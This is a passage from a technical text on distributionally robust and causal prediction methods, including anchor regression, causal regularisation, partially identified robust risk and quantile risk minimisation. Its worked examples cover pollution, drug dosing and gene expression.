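One of Rothenhäusler and colleagues' examples has a single input and a hidden variable. To make it concrete, let $X$ be a person's exposure to air pollution, $Y$ the severity of a lung disease and $H$ poverty, which the data do not record. Poverty raises both exposure and severity. There are two training cities, one with dirty air ($A=1$) and one with clean air ($A=-1$), each supplying half the data:

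$$X=A+H+\varepsilon_X,\qquad Y=X+2H+\varepsilon_Y.$$

Here $H$ and the two noise terms are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. In a new city, a constant $t$ replaces $A$, and the mean squared error of the predictor $bX$ is

$$(1-b)^2t^2+(3-b)^2+(1-b)^2+1.$$

The worst case over the set has $t^2=\gamma$, and the coefficient that minimises the error there is

$$b=\frac{\gamma+4}{\gamma+2}.$$

The table shows the error of four coefficients in cities with increasingly large shifts. A shift of $t^2=1$ is as strong as those in training.

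| $\gamma$ | Coefficient $b$ | $t^2=0$ | $t^2=1$ | $t^2=5$ | $t^2=25$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | **3.0** | 4.0 | 8.0 | 28.0 |
| 1 (least squares) | 5/3 | 3.2 | **3.7** | 5.4 | 14.3 |
| 5 | 9/7 | 4.0 | 4.1 | **4.4** | 6.1 |
| Unlimited (causal) | 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | **5.0** |

Each of the four coefficients has the lowest error in only one column. The causal coefficient has the same error in every city, but in a city with no shift that error is two thirds higher than the lowest achievable. Its error is lower than that of the coefficient for $\gamma=5$ only when $t^2$ exceeds 12, which means a shift about three and a half times as large as those in training.

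The coefficients differ because exposure is both a cause of the disease and a sign of poverty. One unit of exposure causes one unit of severity, so the causal coefficient is 1. Within a city, half the variation in exposure comes from poverty, so a person with one extra unit of exposure has half a unit more poverty on average. That poverty adds another unit of severity, which makes the best coefficient 2. If a new city has much dirtier air, its residents' high exposure no longer indicates poverty, and a coefficient of 2 greatly overestimates how ill they are.

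The cost of choosing the wrong strength has a simple formula. If the developer plans for $\gamma$ and the new city has $t^2=s$, the error exceeds the lowest possible one by

$$\frac{4(s-\gamma)^2}{(\gamma+2)^2(s+2)}.$$

This excess is never more than 2 when the set is too broad, however large $\gamma$ is, but it grows without limit as $s$ increases when the set is too narrow. The excess from too broad a set depends on how much information the causal predictor leaves out, so the small excess here is not a general reason to prefer broad sets. If poverty's effect on severity were 10 instead of 2, the causal coefficient would have an error of 101 in a city with no shift, compared with 51 for the best coefficient.

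Large shifts may also be rare. Suppose 95% of future cities have no shift and 5% have $t^2=25$. The average error is then 3.8 for least squares, 4.1 for $\gamma=5$ and 5.0 for the causal coefficient. Because the error is linear in $t^2$, a developer can minimise the average error over cities by setting $\gamma$ to the average value of $t^2$, which is 1.25 here.

In this example, group DRO and REx would both return the least-squares coefficient, 5/3, rather than the more robust coefficients. Both methods use differences in risk between the training cities, but for any given $b$ the risk is the same in both cities, because $t^2=1$ in each. On average, the least-squares coefficient overestimates severity by 2/3 in the dirty city and underestimates it by 2/3 in the clean one. Anchor regression penalises exactly these average errors.

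### A broad set in the wrong direction

A perturbation set can allow shifts of any size and still leave out the one that occurs. In another of Rothenhäusler and colleagues' examples, the anchor acts on the hidden variable instead of the input. In terms of the pollution story, the two cities now differ in poverty:

$$H=A+\varepsilon_H,\qquad X=H+\varepsilon_X,\qquad Y=X+2H+\varepsilon_Y.$$

One unit of exposure still causes one unit of severity, so the causal coefficient is still 1. But if a new city's poverty shifts by $t$, the causal coefficient's error is $5+4t^2$, which is 5 with no shift, 25 at $t^2=5$ and 105 at $t^2=25$. The error grows because poverty has changed and the causal coefficient does not use the information about poverty that exposure provides.

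Anchor regression trained on these two cities gives $b=(3\gamma+4)/(\gamma+2)$, which rises from 2 towards 3 as $\gamma$ grows. Its errors for each $\gamma$ are the same as in the table. The coefficient 3 has an error of 5 however much poverty shifts, but in the original example its error is also $5+4t^2$ if the air gets dirtier for reasons unrelated to poverty. The coefficients 1 and 3 are thus each optimal over a different set of unlimited shifts, and each has unlimited error on the other's set.

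A developer could include both directions by training on cities that differ independently in air quality and poverty. If both anchors have variance 1, the best coefficient is 2 for every $\gamma$, and its worst-case error is $2\gamma+3$. At $\gamma=5$ this is 13, compared with 4.4 for a set that includes only shifts in air quality. If only air quality then changes, with $t^2=5$, the broader set's coefficient has an error of 8.0 instead of 4.4. Rothenhäusler and colleagues warn more generally that anchors for shifts that never occur can make the predictor too conservative.

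With both anchors, no coefficient keeps the worst-case error bounded as $\gamma$ grows without limit, because a coefficient that removes the effect of one shift leaves the effect of the other. The developer can test for this problem in the training data by checking whether any predictor has zero average error at every value of the anchors.

The causal perturbation set excludes shifts that act directly on the target, but these are sometimes the ones worth guarding against. Rothenhäusler and colleagues imagine predicting a city's economic output from its pollution, using data from periods that differ in output. More output produces more pollution, so they recommend protecting against shifts in output rather than in pollution.

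### Choosing the strength

Sometimes the choice of $\gamma$ makes no difference to the coefficients. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that if $\gamma=0$ and the limit of very large $\gamma$ give the same coefficients, every value in between does too. If some predictor also has zero average error at every anchor value, the common solution has the same risk under every shift in the training directions. In the pollution example, the best coefficient would be 1 for every $\gamma$ if poverty had no effect on severity. A developer can check whether the coefficients at the two extremes agree before deciding how strong a shift to expect.

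If the solutions differ, the developer has to judge how far future domains might shift from the training domains. *Deconfounding and Causal Regularization for Stability and External Validity* (2020) interprets $\gamma$ as a multiple of the variation observed in training. A developer who expects the next city to differ by up to three times as much as the training cities would set $\gamma$ to 9, because $\gamma$ multiplies the square of the shift.

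Bühlmann describes two alternatives to setting $\gamma$ in advance. One is to hold out whole domains, train on the rest and choose the $\gamma$ with the lowest worst-case error on the held-out domains. The other is to choose a quantile of the error across values of the anchor. If all the variables are jointly normal, the anchor regression objective equals that quantile when $\gamma$ is the same quantile of a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. Setting $\gamma$ to 3.84, for example, would then minimise the error that 95% of domains stay below. *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts* (2026) builds instead on conditional value at risk, which averages over the worst share of outcomes.

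Both alternatives assume that future domains vary in the same way as the training domains. Rothenhäusler and colleagues make this precise for domain labels by assuming that the new domain's shift comes from the same normal distribution as the training domains' shifts. No amount of data from the training domains can confirm this assumption. The two cities in the pollution example would supply the same data whether the next city had a shift of 0 or 5, but the best coefficient would be 2 for a shift of 0 and 1.07 for a shift of 5. Leaving out a domain doesn't help when there are only two, because the anchor doesn't vary within the one that remains.

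### Bicycle rentals and gene expression

Rothenhäusler and colleagues tested the method on 17,379 hourly counts of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. The inputs were temperature, perceived temperature, humidity and wind speed, and the anchor was the date. They divided the two years of data into five consecutive blocks, trained on four and tested on the fifth, then compared quantiles of the average error per day.

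As $\gamma$ grew, errors fell on the worst days and rose slightly on the best ones, broadly as the theory predicts. The best $\gamma$ was about 2 for the 90% quantile and about 0.35 for the 5% quantile, whereas the formula for normal variables gives 2.71 and 0.004. Rothenhäusler and colleagues therefore recommend choosing $\gamma$ by cross-validation rather than by the formula. They also advise against using the limit of very large $\gamma$, because the direction and strength of the shifts usually change somewhat between training and test data.

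At the 90% quantile, anchor regression's error was 10% lower than that of least squares. This reduction was measured with the value of $\gamma$ that did best on the test blocks, so it would probably be smaller if $\gamma$ were chosen beforehand.

They also asked whether relationships between genes found in one human tissue reappear in another. The data covered 12,948 genes in 13 tissues, and the anchors were recorded characteristics of the samples, such as the donor's sex, and estimated sources of unwanted variation. They ranked each relationship by the smallest size its coefficient took as $\gamma$ varied from 0 to 1. More of the top-ranked relationships reappeared in other tissues than with the lasso, a standard regression method that sets many coefficients to zero. This is evidence about which relationships are stable, but it doesn't establish that the predictions transfer. The lasso explained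 37% of the variance on new data from the same tissue, but in a different tissue it did slightly worse on average than predicting the mean.

### When the anchor is measured with noise

A developer may have only a rough measurement of what differs between domains, such as a survey question that partly reflects poverty. Oberst, Thams and colleagues (2021), in *Regularizing towards Causal Invariance*, show that using such a proxy in place of the anchor shrinks the perturbation set. Suppose there is one anchor with variance 1, and a share $\rho$ of the proxy's variance comes from the anchor, the rest being noise. The set then contains shifts with a mean square of up to

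$$1+(\gamma-1)\rho$$

instead of $\gamma$. With $\gamma=5$, the limit is 3 if half the proxy's variance is noise, and 1.4 if nine tenths is. In the original pollution example, the worst error over shifts up to $t^2=5$ rises from 4.43 to 4.52 in the first case and to 5.07 in the second. Least squares has a worst error of 5.44, so a very noisy proxy loses most of the benefit.

A developer who knew $\rho$ could compensate by raising $\gamma$, but a developer generally cannot tell from one proxy how much of its variation is noise. With several anchors, even knowing the noise may not be enough, because noise can shrink the set more in some directions than in others. Raising $\gamma$ until the set covers every intended shift then also adds shifts the developer did not want to guard against.

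Two proxies with independent noise solve the problem. Write $R$ for the prediction error and $W$ and $Z$ for the proxies. The penalty with one proxy, and the version that Oberst and colleagues propose for two, are

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[RW]^2}{\mathbb{E}[W^2]}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{\mathbb{E}[RW]\,\mathbb{E}[RZ]}{\mathbb{E}[WZ]}.$$

Noise in $W$ increases $\mathbb{E}[W^2]$, which makes the one-proxy penalty too small. The noise does not affect $\mathbb{E}[WZ]$, because it is unrelated to $Z$. Oberst and colleagues prove that the two-proxy penalty gives the same guarantee as observing the anchor. Both proxies have to reflect every direction in which the anchors vary, so one survey question about income and another about air quality would not be enough.

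Anchor regression treats an increase and a decrease of the same size alike, but a developer may know which to expect, for example if the model will next be used in a poorer city. A targeted version centres the perturbation set on the expected shift. It takes an expected mean and covariance for the anchors and minimises the error for those values. In simulations, it did better than anchor regression when the expected shift occurred, but worse on the training distribution.

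#### Pollution in five Chinese cities

Oberst and colleagues tested these methods on hourly air pollution in five Chinese cities, with weather measurements as inputs. For each city they trained on three seasons and tested on the fourth, which gave 20 tests. Temperature was the proxy, and the main methods could not use it as an input. They chose $\gamma$ by leaving out each training season in turn.

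In 11 of the 20 tests, this procedure selected $\gamma=1$, which is least squares. In the other nine, it selected 41, the largest value allowed. Three seasons of data are apparently too little to identify a strength in between.

| Method, in the nine tests with $\gamma=41$ | Average squared error | Tests won against least squares | Largest increase in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.537 | | |
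| Anchor regression with temperature | 0.531 | 6 | 0.006 |
| Targeted version with temperature | 0.525 | 8 | 0.001 |

The improvements are about 1% and 2%. The targeted version had the advantage of using the mean and variance of temperature in the test season, which a developer might get from a forecast. Oberst and colleagues also created two artificial proxies by adding noise to temperature. Anchor regression had an average error of 0.531 with one proxy or both, but only a tenth of each proxy's variance was noise, so the second proxy had little to correct.

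### Sets built from variances and covariances

*Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* removes the need for an anchor and for a linear model of how the data arise. It uses two training domains and describes each by its second moments, the averages of the squares and products of the variables. The perturbation set contains every distribution whose second moments stay within a limit: the average of the two domains plus $\gamma/2$ times a measure of the difference between them. For a linear predictor with coefficients $\beta$, the worst-case risk over this set is

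$$\frac{R_1(\beta)+R_2(\beta)}{2}+\frac{\gamma}{2}(\beta-\beta^*)^{\top}G(\beta-\beta^*).$$

At $\beta^*$, a small change in the coefficients changes both domains' risks by the same amount. The matrix $G$ measures how much the inputs' second moments differ between the domains, counting increases and decreases alike, so the penalty is heaviest in the directions where the domains differ most. In this method, $\gamma=0$ gives least squares and a very large $\gamma$ gives $\beta^*$.

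When the anchor is a label for two domains, anchor regression uses only the difference between their average errors, which gives one condition regardless of the number of inputs. In a simulation with two inputs, where each domain shifted a different input, causal regularisation approached the causal coefficients as $\gamma$ grew and anchor regression did not. Causal regularisation uses second moments, which can also be equal in domains that differ. In the pollution example, $X^2$ and $XY$ have the same averages in both cities, so causal regularisation would give the least-squares coefficient for every $\gamma$ unless the developer added a constant term to the predictor.

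The limit $\beta^*$ equals the causal coefficients only under further conditions. In one simulation, $X_1$ causes $Y$ and $Y$ causes $X_2$, and the second domain shifts all three. The causal coefficients of $X_1$ and $X_2$ are 1 and 0, but the estimated limits are 0.44 and −0.92. The predictor relies heavily on $X_2$, even though it is an effect of $Y$, because $X_2$ carries information about the shift in $Y$.

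In the paper, $\gamma$ is the value that minimises the penalty term on held-out data from the same two domains. With unlimited data, this rule would always select the largest $\gamma$, because increasing $\gamma$ moves the coefficients closer to $\beta^*$. In two simulations it selected the largest candidate value, 30. The choice therefore depends on how precisely the developer can estimate $\beta^*$, not on how strong future shifts will be.

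In an experiment on human retinal cells, the activity of one gene was predicted from that of nine others. One training domain contained 11,485 unaltered cells, and the other contained 1,120 cells in which researchers had intervened on one of four input genes. The 417 test domains came from interventions on other genes. The rule gave $\gamma=1.93$. Least squares had a lower error than causal regularisation in about 75% of the test domains, mostly by small margins, but causal regularisation had larger advantages in a few.

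By the paper's approximate classification, 121 test domains were already inside the set for $\gamma=0$, where least squares is optimal. Increasing $\gamma$ to 1.93 added 77 more and left 219 outside. The broader set was therefore unnecessary or still too narrow for most of the test domains.

With only 100 cells from each training domain, the rule selected a smaller value, 0.28, and least squares had the lower error in 22.8% of the test domains. The test domains were the same, so the reversal came from the smaller training sample. Least squares is less precise with so few cells, and the penalty seems to have helped mainly by making the estimates more stable.

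## Shifts in directions the training domains never showed

Anchor regression protects only against shifts in the directions in which the training domains differ, but a new domain may also shift in other directions. Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, ask how much protection is possible when the perturbation set includes these other shifts. The training data then only narrow a predictor's worst-case risk down to a range of values, which is what "partially identified" means.

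### Which coefficients the training domains reveal

In the model that Kostin and colleagues analyse, domain $e$ adds a shift $A_e$ to the inputs:

$$X_e=A_e+\eta,\qquad Y_e=\beta^{\top}X_e+\xi.$$

The true coefficients $\beta$ and the joint distribution of the noise terms $\eta$ and $\xi$ are the same in every domain. The shift is independent of the noise, but $\eta$ and $\xi$ may be correlated, for example because a hidden variable affects both. One training domain, the reference, has no shift.

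The span of observed shifts, $\mathcal{S}$, contains every direction in which some training domain moved the inputs, along with all combinations of those directions. To see why it matters, compare the average product of inputs and target in domain $e$ with that in the reference domain:

$$\mathbb{E}[X_eY_e]-\mathbb{E}[X_0Y_0]=\mathbb{E}[A_eA_e^{\top}]\,\beta.$$

The developer can estimate the left-hand side, and can estimate the matrix $\mathbb{E}[A_eA_e^{\top}]$ from how the inputs' second moments differ between the two domains. Multiplying $\beta$ by this matrix removes any part of it at right angles to $\mathcal{S}$. The developer can therefore learn from the training domains only the part of $\beta$ that lies in $\mathcal{S}$, which we can call $\beta_{\mathcal{S}}$.

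A domain that shifts every example by the same amount adds at most one direction. With ten inputs, the developer would need ten such domains besides the reference domain to learn all the coefficients. Rosenfeld and colleagues found a similar requirement for IRM. A domain whose shift varies from one example to the next can add several directions.

Consider an example with two inputs, in the same setting as the pollution example. Let $X_1$ be exposure to air pollution, $X_2$ the dose of a drug relative to the usual dose, and $Y$ the severity of a lung disease. Doctors give more of the drug to frail patients, and the data do not record frailty, $H$:

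$$X_1=A_1+N_1,\qquad X_2=A_2+H,\qquad Y=X_1+\beta_2X_2+(1-\beta_2)H+N_Y.$$

The variables $N_1$, $H$ and $N_Y$ are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. One training city has dirtier air than the other, but doctors prescribe in the same way in both, so $A_2=0$ and $X_2=H$. The last equation then reduces to

$$Y=X_1+X_2+N_Y,$$

whatever the value of $\beta_2$. If $\beta_2=1$, the drug makes the disease worse. If $\beta_2=0$, it does nothing, and patients on high doses are more ill only because they are frailer. If $\beta_2=-1$, it helps, but frailty does twice as much harm as each unit of the drug does good. All three versions produce exactly the same training data, so collecting more data from the same two cities would not help to choose between them.

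They differ as soon as doctors in a new city prescribe $t$ units more to everyone, because average severity then changes by $\beta_2t$. The predictor $X_1+b_2X_2$ has a mean squared error of

$$1+(1-b_2)^2+(\beta_2-b_2)^2t^2,$$

and the developer does not know $\beta_2$.

### A second maximum

Kostin and colleagues' solution is to take the worst case over the unknown coefficients as well. Let $\Theta$ be the set of all models that fit the training domains equally well, and let $\mathcal{F}_\theta$ be the perturbation set if model $\theta$ is the true one. The objective is

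$$\min_b\;\max_{\theta\in\Theta}\;\max_{P\in\mathcal{F}_\theta}\;R_P(b).$$

This is the usual worst-case objective over a larger perturbation set, the union of all the sets $\mathcal{F}_\theta$. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* proposed a closely related quantity at about the same time, but it assumes the causal graph is known, which Kostin and colleagues do not require.

The size of the shifts also needs a limit. Kostin and colleagues allow shifts of strength $\gamma$ in directions inside the span, described by a matrix $M$, and shifts of strength $\gamma'$ in new directions, given by the columns of a matrix $R$. The two inner maxima then have a closed form:

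$$R_0(b)+\gamma(\beta_{\mathcal{S}}-b)^{\top}M(\beta_{\mathcal{S}}-b)+\gamma'\big(C_\perp+\|R^{\top}b\|\big)^2.$$

Kostin and colleagues name the three terms as follows:

- The reference risk, $R_0(b)$, is the predictor's risk in the reference domain, which the developer can measure.
- The invariance term penalises differences between the predictor's coefficients and the true ones in directions the training domains did reveal. It has the same role as the penalty in anchor regression.
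- The non-identifiability term covers the new directions. $C_\perp$ is the greatest possible length of the unknown part of $\beta$, and $\|R^{\top}b\|$ measures how much the predictor relies on the new directions. The two lengths add up because, in the worst case, the unknown part of $\beta$ points the opposite way from the predictor.

If $\gamma'=0$, the last term vanishes and the developer can calculate the worst-case risk without knowing all of $\beta$. Anchor regression assumes this case.

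The formula depends on an upper limit $C$ on the length of the whole vector $\beta$, which gives $C_\perp=\sqrt{C^2-\|\beta_{\mathcal{S}}\|^2}$. Without a limit, the drug's effect could be arbitrarily large in either direction, so every predictor would have an infinite worst-case risk and the objective could not be used to rank them. The developer has to choose $C$ from outside knowledge, since the training data are compatible with any value of $\beta_2$. The choice also depends on units, because a coefficient per gram is a thousand times the same coefficient per milligram.

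### When to ignore an input

Suppose the developer in the drug example is confident that $\beta_2$ lies between −1 and 1, so $C_\perp=1$. The best coefficient on pollution is 1, because the training cities reveal its effect. The worst-case error over shifts of size up to $t$ in the drug dose is then

$$1+(1-b_2)^2+(1+|b_2|)^2t^2.$$

| $t^2$ | Best $b_2$ | Worst error, best $b_2$ | Worst error, $b_2=1$ | Worst error, $b_2=0$ |
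|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.25 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 0 | 6.0 | 17.0 | 6.0 |

The best coefficient falls from 1 to 0 as the possible shift grows, and stays at 0 once $t^2$ reaches 1. The predictor then does not use the drug, although the drug is informative in both training cities. Kostin and colleagues prove that, in general, the best predictor "abstains" from using the new directions when shifts in them are strong enough. Their formula for a sufficient strength gives 2 here, twice the exact threshold.

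Ignoring the drug is best because 0 is the midpoint of the possible effects. The true effect may be more than 1 away from any other coefficient. The worst-case error still grows without limit as $t$ grows, since the drug may have an effect that the predictor leaves out. Unlimited shifts in air quality add nothing to the error, because the predictor has the right coefficient for pollution.

Least squares, group DRO, REx, IRM and anchor regression with any $\gamma$ all give the coefficient $b_2=1$, because it has the lowest possible risk in both cities and its average error is zero in each. A developer who checked would find that anchor regression's coefficients do not change with $\gamma$, but that check covers only shifts in air quality.

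The predictor that ignores the drug does worse than least squares if the drug is harmful. At $t^2=4$ and $\beta_2=1$, its error is 6, while least squares has an error of 1. At the same $t^2$, it does better if the drug has no effect (2 versus 5) or if the drug helps, with $\beta_2=-1$ (6 versus 17).

The conclusion also depends on where the limits on $\beta_2$ are centred. If the developer knew the effect was between 0 and 2, least squares would be the best choice for every $t$. If it were between −1 and 0, the best coefficient would be −0.5 for any $t^2$ of 3 or more, the opposite sign from the association in the data. A limit on the length of $\beta$ allows for as much harm as benefit, which would be a strange assumption for a drug that has passed clinical trials.

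Anchor regression is close to optimal when the unseen shifts are very small, but its disadvantage grows as they get stronger. In simulations with 15 inputs and six observed directions of shift, the errors of least squares and anchor regression rose much faster than that of the new method as unseen shifts grew. The simulations favoured the new method because it was given the correct shift strength and Kostin and colleagues chose the true coefficients to be as damaging as possible.

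### The gene-expression experiment

A test on real data lacked this advantage. Kostin and colleagues used measurements of gene activity in single cells, some from experiments in which researchers had suppressed one gene. They selected 28 genes that are always active and predicted the activity of each from that of the three genes most strongly correlated with it.

Each problem had three training sets, one for each input gene. Each set combined 10,691 unaltered cells with 20 cells in which that gene's activity was suppressed. In the test data, 0%, 33%, 67% or 100% of the cells came from interventions on the other two input genes, which represent unseen shifts, and the rest came from the intervention used in training. Kostin and colleagues also varied the strength of the shift by testing first on the cells closest to the unaltered average and then including more distant ones.

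With no unseen shifts, anchor regression and DRIG, a related method that also uses changes in variance, had the lowest errors. At 33% unseen shifts, both did worse than least squares, and the new method did best. Its lead over anchor regression and DRIG widened at 67% and 100%. The older robust methods' errors also rose considerably as the shifts got stronger, while the new method's error stayed fairly stable. The published curves show mean squared error, averaged over the 28 genes and three training sets, on a scale from 0.1 to 0.5.

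This reversal matters because anchor regression's guarantee applies at 0%, and a developer cannot tell from the training cells which condition will hold for the test cells. The experiment is weaker evidence for the particular formula. Kostin and colleagues set $\gamma=50$ and $C_\perp=1$ for every problem, and a penalty that large probably made the predictor rely very little on the unseen directions. A simpler method that shrank the coefficients in those directions towards zero might have done as well.

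The developer can estimate the span $\mathcal{S}$ from the training inputs and so learn which directions remain untested, but not whether the next domain will move in them or how far. Kostin and colleagues suggest using this information to choose the next intervention. In the drug example, one more city with different prescribing habits would reveal $\beta_2$, whereas ten more cities that differed only in air quality would not.

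### A few labelled examples from the test domain

Another way to handle shifts the training domains never showed is to label a few examples from the new domain. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, study how many are needed. This approach is domain adaptation rather than domain generalisation, because it considers one fixed test domain instead of a perturbation set.

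In the paper's main example, $X_1$ and $X_2$ cause the target, and $X_3$ and $X_4$ are effects of it. The training domains differ only in $X_1$. In the test domain, $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$ each shift by $t$. The table gives the test risk of linear predictors trained on different sets of inputs.

| Inputs used | Test risk | $t=0$ | $t=1$ | $t=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | $1/3+t^2/9$ | 0.33 | 0.44 | 1.33 |
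| $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_4$ | $1/2$ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | $1$ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| $X_1$ only | $2+t^2$ | 2.00 | 3.00 | 11.00 |

IRM, V-REx and group DRO use all four inputs, as ordinary training does. Invariant causal prediction selects only $X_1$, the one cause that can be identified from the training domains, and a predictor based on $X_1$ alone has the highest risk in the table. Finding one true cause therefore does not protect a predictor against a shift in another cause.

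All eight sets of inputs that include $X_1$ look invariant in training. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues train a predictor on each and use the labelled test examples to discard the bad ones. Large shifts make this easier, because the risk of the unstable predictors grows with the square of the shift size $t$. Ruling them out takes a number of labelled examples proportional to $1/t^2$, above a minimum that depends on the number of inputs. In simulations, four examples were too few at medium shifts, and eight gave a markedly lower error. No method can reliably choose the better of two candidates whose risks differ by $\Delta$ without a number of labelled examples proportional to $1/\Delta$.

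Real data may not yield such a list of candidates. In an experiment with ten genes, invariant causal prediction rejected every set of inputs, which Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues attribute to unobserved influences on the genes, so they had to consider all 512 subsets of the nine input genes.

### Where the linear analysis may not carry over

Kostin, Gnecco and Yang's closed form requires linear relations, squared error and shifts that add to the inputs. It does not cover shifts that act directly on the target or on hidden variables, such as the change in poverty in the second pollution example. If the relation is nonlinear, a large shift in a familiar direction can still take inputs outside the range seen in training. For images, a change of background is not a fixed direction in pixel space. Kostin and colleagues expect their results to extend to shifts that are linear in a learned representation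 of the input, but they leave both this extension and classification tasks to future work.

Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments*, note that DRIG's guarantee, like anchor regression's, depends on linearity. Their own method does not need observed shifts. If the noise in the target is independent of the causal predictor's output, that predictor's average squared error is the same for low predictions as for high ones. A predictor that uses an effect of the target often lacks this property. The method penalises a predictor when its average squared error varies with its predictions, which amounts to creating artificial domains by reweighting the training examples.

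In a linear test with one cause and one effect of the target, ERM had an error of 2.86 on the training distribution and between 8.93 and 13.86 when the effect's mechanism changed. The new method's error stayed at about 4.0 throughout, the same as the causal predictor's. The noise was deliberately non-Gaussian, because with Gaussian variables the least-squares predictor also passes the test. With a neural network and a nonlinear relation, the improvement was less complete. At one penalty setting, the error under the most damaging shift fell from 5.01 to 3.01, while the causal predictor's error was about 1.

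This method relies on an assumption about the noise instead of observed variation. Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues say a single distribution cannot confirm that assumption. The method would not solve the drug example. If the noise $N_Y$ is independent of both inputs, the least-squares predictor has the same squared error at every prediction and the lowest risk, so the method would select it whether the drug helps or harms.

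## Guarantees that name no perturbation set

A developer who cannot say how a new domain will differ from the training domains has two options. The developer can assume that the training domains and the new domain are all drawn at random from the same population, or assume nothing about the new domain and give a weaker guarantee.

### One distribution over domains

Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning*, develop an approach that Blanchard, Lee and Scott introduced in 2011. They suppose that there is a probability distribution $\mathbb{Q}$ over domains, and that the training and test domains are independent draws from it. The objective is the lowest average risk:

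$$\min_f\;\mathbb{E}_{e\sim\mathbb{Q}}\big[R_e(f)\big].$$

The motivating example is a blood test that measures several properties of each cell. Each patient is a domain, and the task is to pick out the cells of one type. Measurements vary between patients, but each cell type tends to be high or low on the same properties in everyone, so data from past patients helps identify cells in the next one.

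In this method, the predictor receives a batch of unlabelled inputs from the test domain along with the input to classify. It can therefore label the same cell differently in two patients, depending on the other cells in each patient's batch. If the distribution of inputs determines how labels depend on inputs, the predictor with the lowest average risk is also the best possible one in almost every domain, so there is no trade-off between domains.

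In Colored MNIST, if colour indicates the wrong label with probability $p$, shape and colour agree on a share $0.75-0.5p$ of the images. Agreement is 70% and 65% in the training domains and 30% in the test domain, so unlabelled test images are enough to detect the shift. But a method trained only at 70% and 65% agreement has to extrapolate a long way to infer what 30% implies.

Without the extra batch of inputs, the average risk over domains is the ordinary risk on a mixture of them. ERM with equally weighted domains estimates this risk but gives no special protection to unusual domains.

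### Between the average and the maximum

Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, argue that minimising average risk over domains is too lax and minimising the maximum is too conservative. A predictor with a low average risk can do badly on a large share of domains. With an average error of 0.25, for example, it could make no errors on three quarters of domains and get everything wrong on the rest. Minimising the maximum gives up accuracy everywhere to guard against domains that may almost never occur.

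Their alternative, quantile risk minimisation, looks for the predictor with the lowest risk level that a new domain stays within with probability $\alpha$:

$$\min_{f,\,t}\;t\quad\text{subject to}\quad\Pr_{e\sim\mathbb{Q}}\big[R_e(f)\le t\big]\ge\alpha.$$

With $\alpha=0.5$ this minimises the median risk over domains. With $\alpha=1$ it minimises the worst-case risk, ignoring only domains that have probability zero.

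One of their simulations uses the familiar model in which $X_1$ causes $Y$ and $Y$ causes $X_2$. The variances of $X_1$ and of the noise in $Y$ are 1 and 2 in every domain. The standard deviation $\sigma_2$ of the noise in $X_2$ varies, and its logarithm is normally distributed with mean 0 and, on the usual reading of their notation, standard deviation 0.5. If the predictor puts a weight of $b$ on $X_2$, the best weight on $X_1$ is $1-b$, and the risk is

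$$2(1-b)^2+b^2\sigma_2^2.$$

The risk rises with $\sigma_2$, so the domain at the 90% quantile of noise is also at the 90% quantile of risk. This makes the exact solutions easy to calculate.

| Objective | Weight on $X_2$ | Risk, median domain | Risk, 90% quantile | Risk, 99% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median ($\alpha=0.5$) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.82 | 4.77 |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.71 | 1.49 | 3.49 |
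| $\alpha=0.9$ | 0.36 | 0.95 | 1.29 | 2.13 |
| $\alpha=0.99$ | 0.16 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.67 |
| Maximum | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Because the noise is unbounded, a predictor that minimises the maximum risk cannot use $X_2$, so it is the causal predictor. In a typical domain, its risk is three times that of the predictor that minimises the median risk. The predictor for $\alpha=0.99$ has lower risk than the causal predictor in more than 99% of domains.

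A quantile does not depend on how high the risk is in the remaining domains. If the risk in the worst 1% of domains doubled, the objective for $\alpha=0.99$ would not change. The developer still has to choose $\alpha$, which plays much the same role as the radius of a ball. Eastwood and colleagues consider $\alpha$ easier to interpret because it is a probability rather than a distance or a penalty weight.

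### Estimating the quantile

The developer doesn't know $\mathbb{Q}$, but only needs the distribution of one number, the risk. Eastwood and colleagues' algorithm works as follows:

1. Calculate the predictor's risk on each training domain.
2. Place a small bell curve over each of these risks and add the curves together, which gives a smooth estimate of the distribution of risk.
3. Find the $\alpha$-quantile of the estimate, and change the predictor's parameters to lower it.

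The smoothing lets the estimate extend beyond the largest training risk. Without it, the estimate would exclude any new domain harder than the hardest training domain. How far the estimate extends depends on the width of the curves. Eastwood and colleagues acknowledge that different rules for setting the width amount to different assumptions about unseen risks.

A simpler version fits a single normal distribution to the training risks. If the risks have mean $\bar R$ and standard deviation $s$, the estimated $\alpha$-quantile is $\bar R+z_\alpha s$, where $z_\alpha$ is the $\alpha$-quantile of a standard normal distribution. Xie and colleagues showed that an objective of this form is a worst case over affine combinations of the training domains with nearly equal weights. For $\alpha$ above 0.5, this version therefore has a perturbation set, and $\alpha$ determines its size.

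As with Xie and colleagues' objective, the normal version ranks shape above colour in Colored MNIST once the multiplier of $s$ exceeds 2, which here means $\alpha$ above about 0.977. In Eastwood and colleagues' experiment, the full algorithm reached 71.4% accuracy in the reversed domain, about the same as V-REx at 71.6%, provided the network had some ordinary training first. This result is little evidence that $\alpha$ is a real probability. Under the fitted normal distribution, the colour predictor's actual error rate of 0.9 in the test domain would be 15 standard deviations above the mean.

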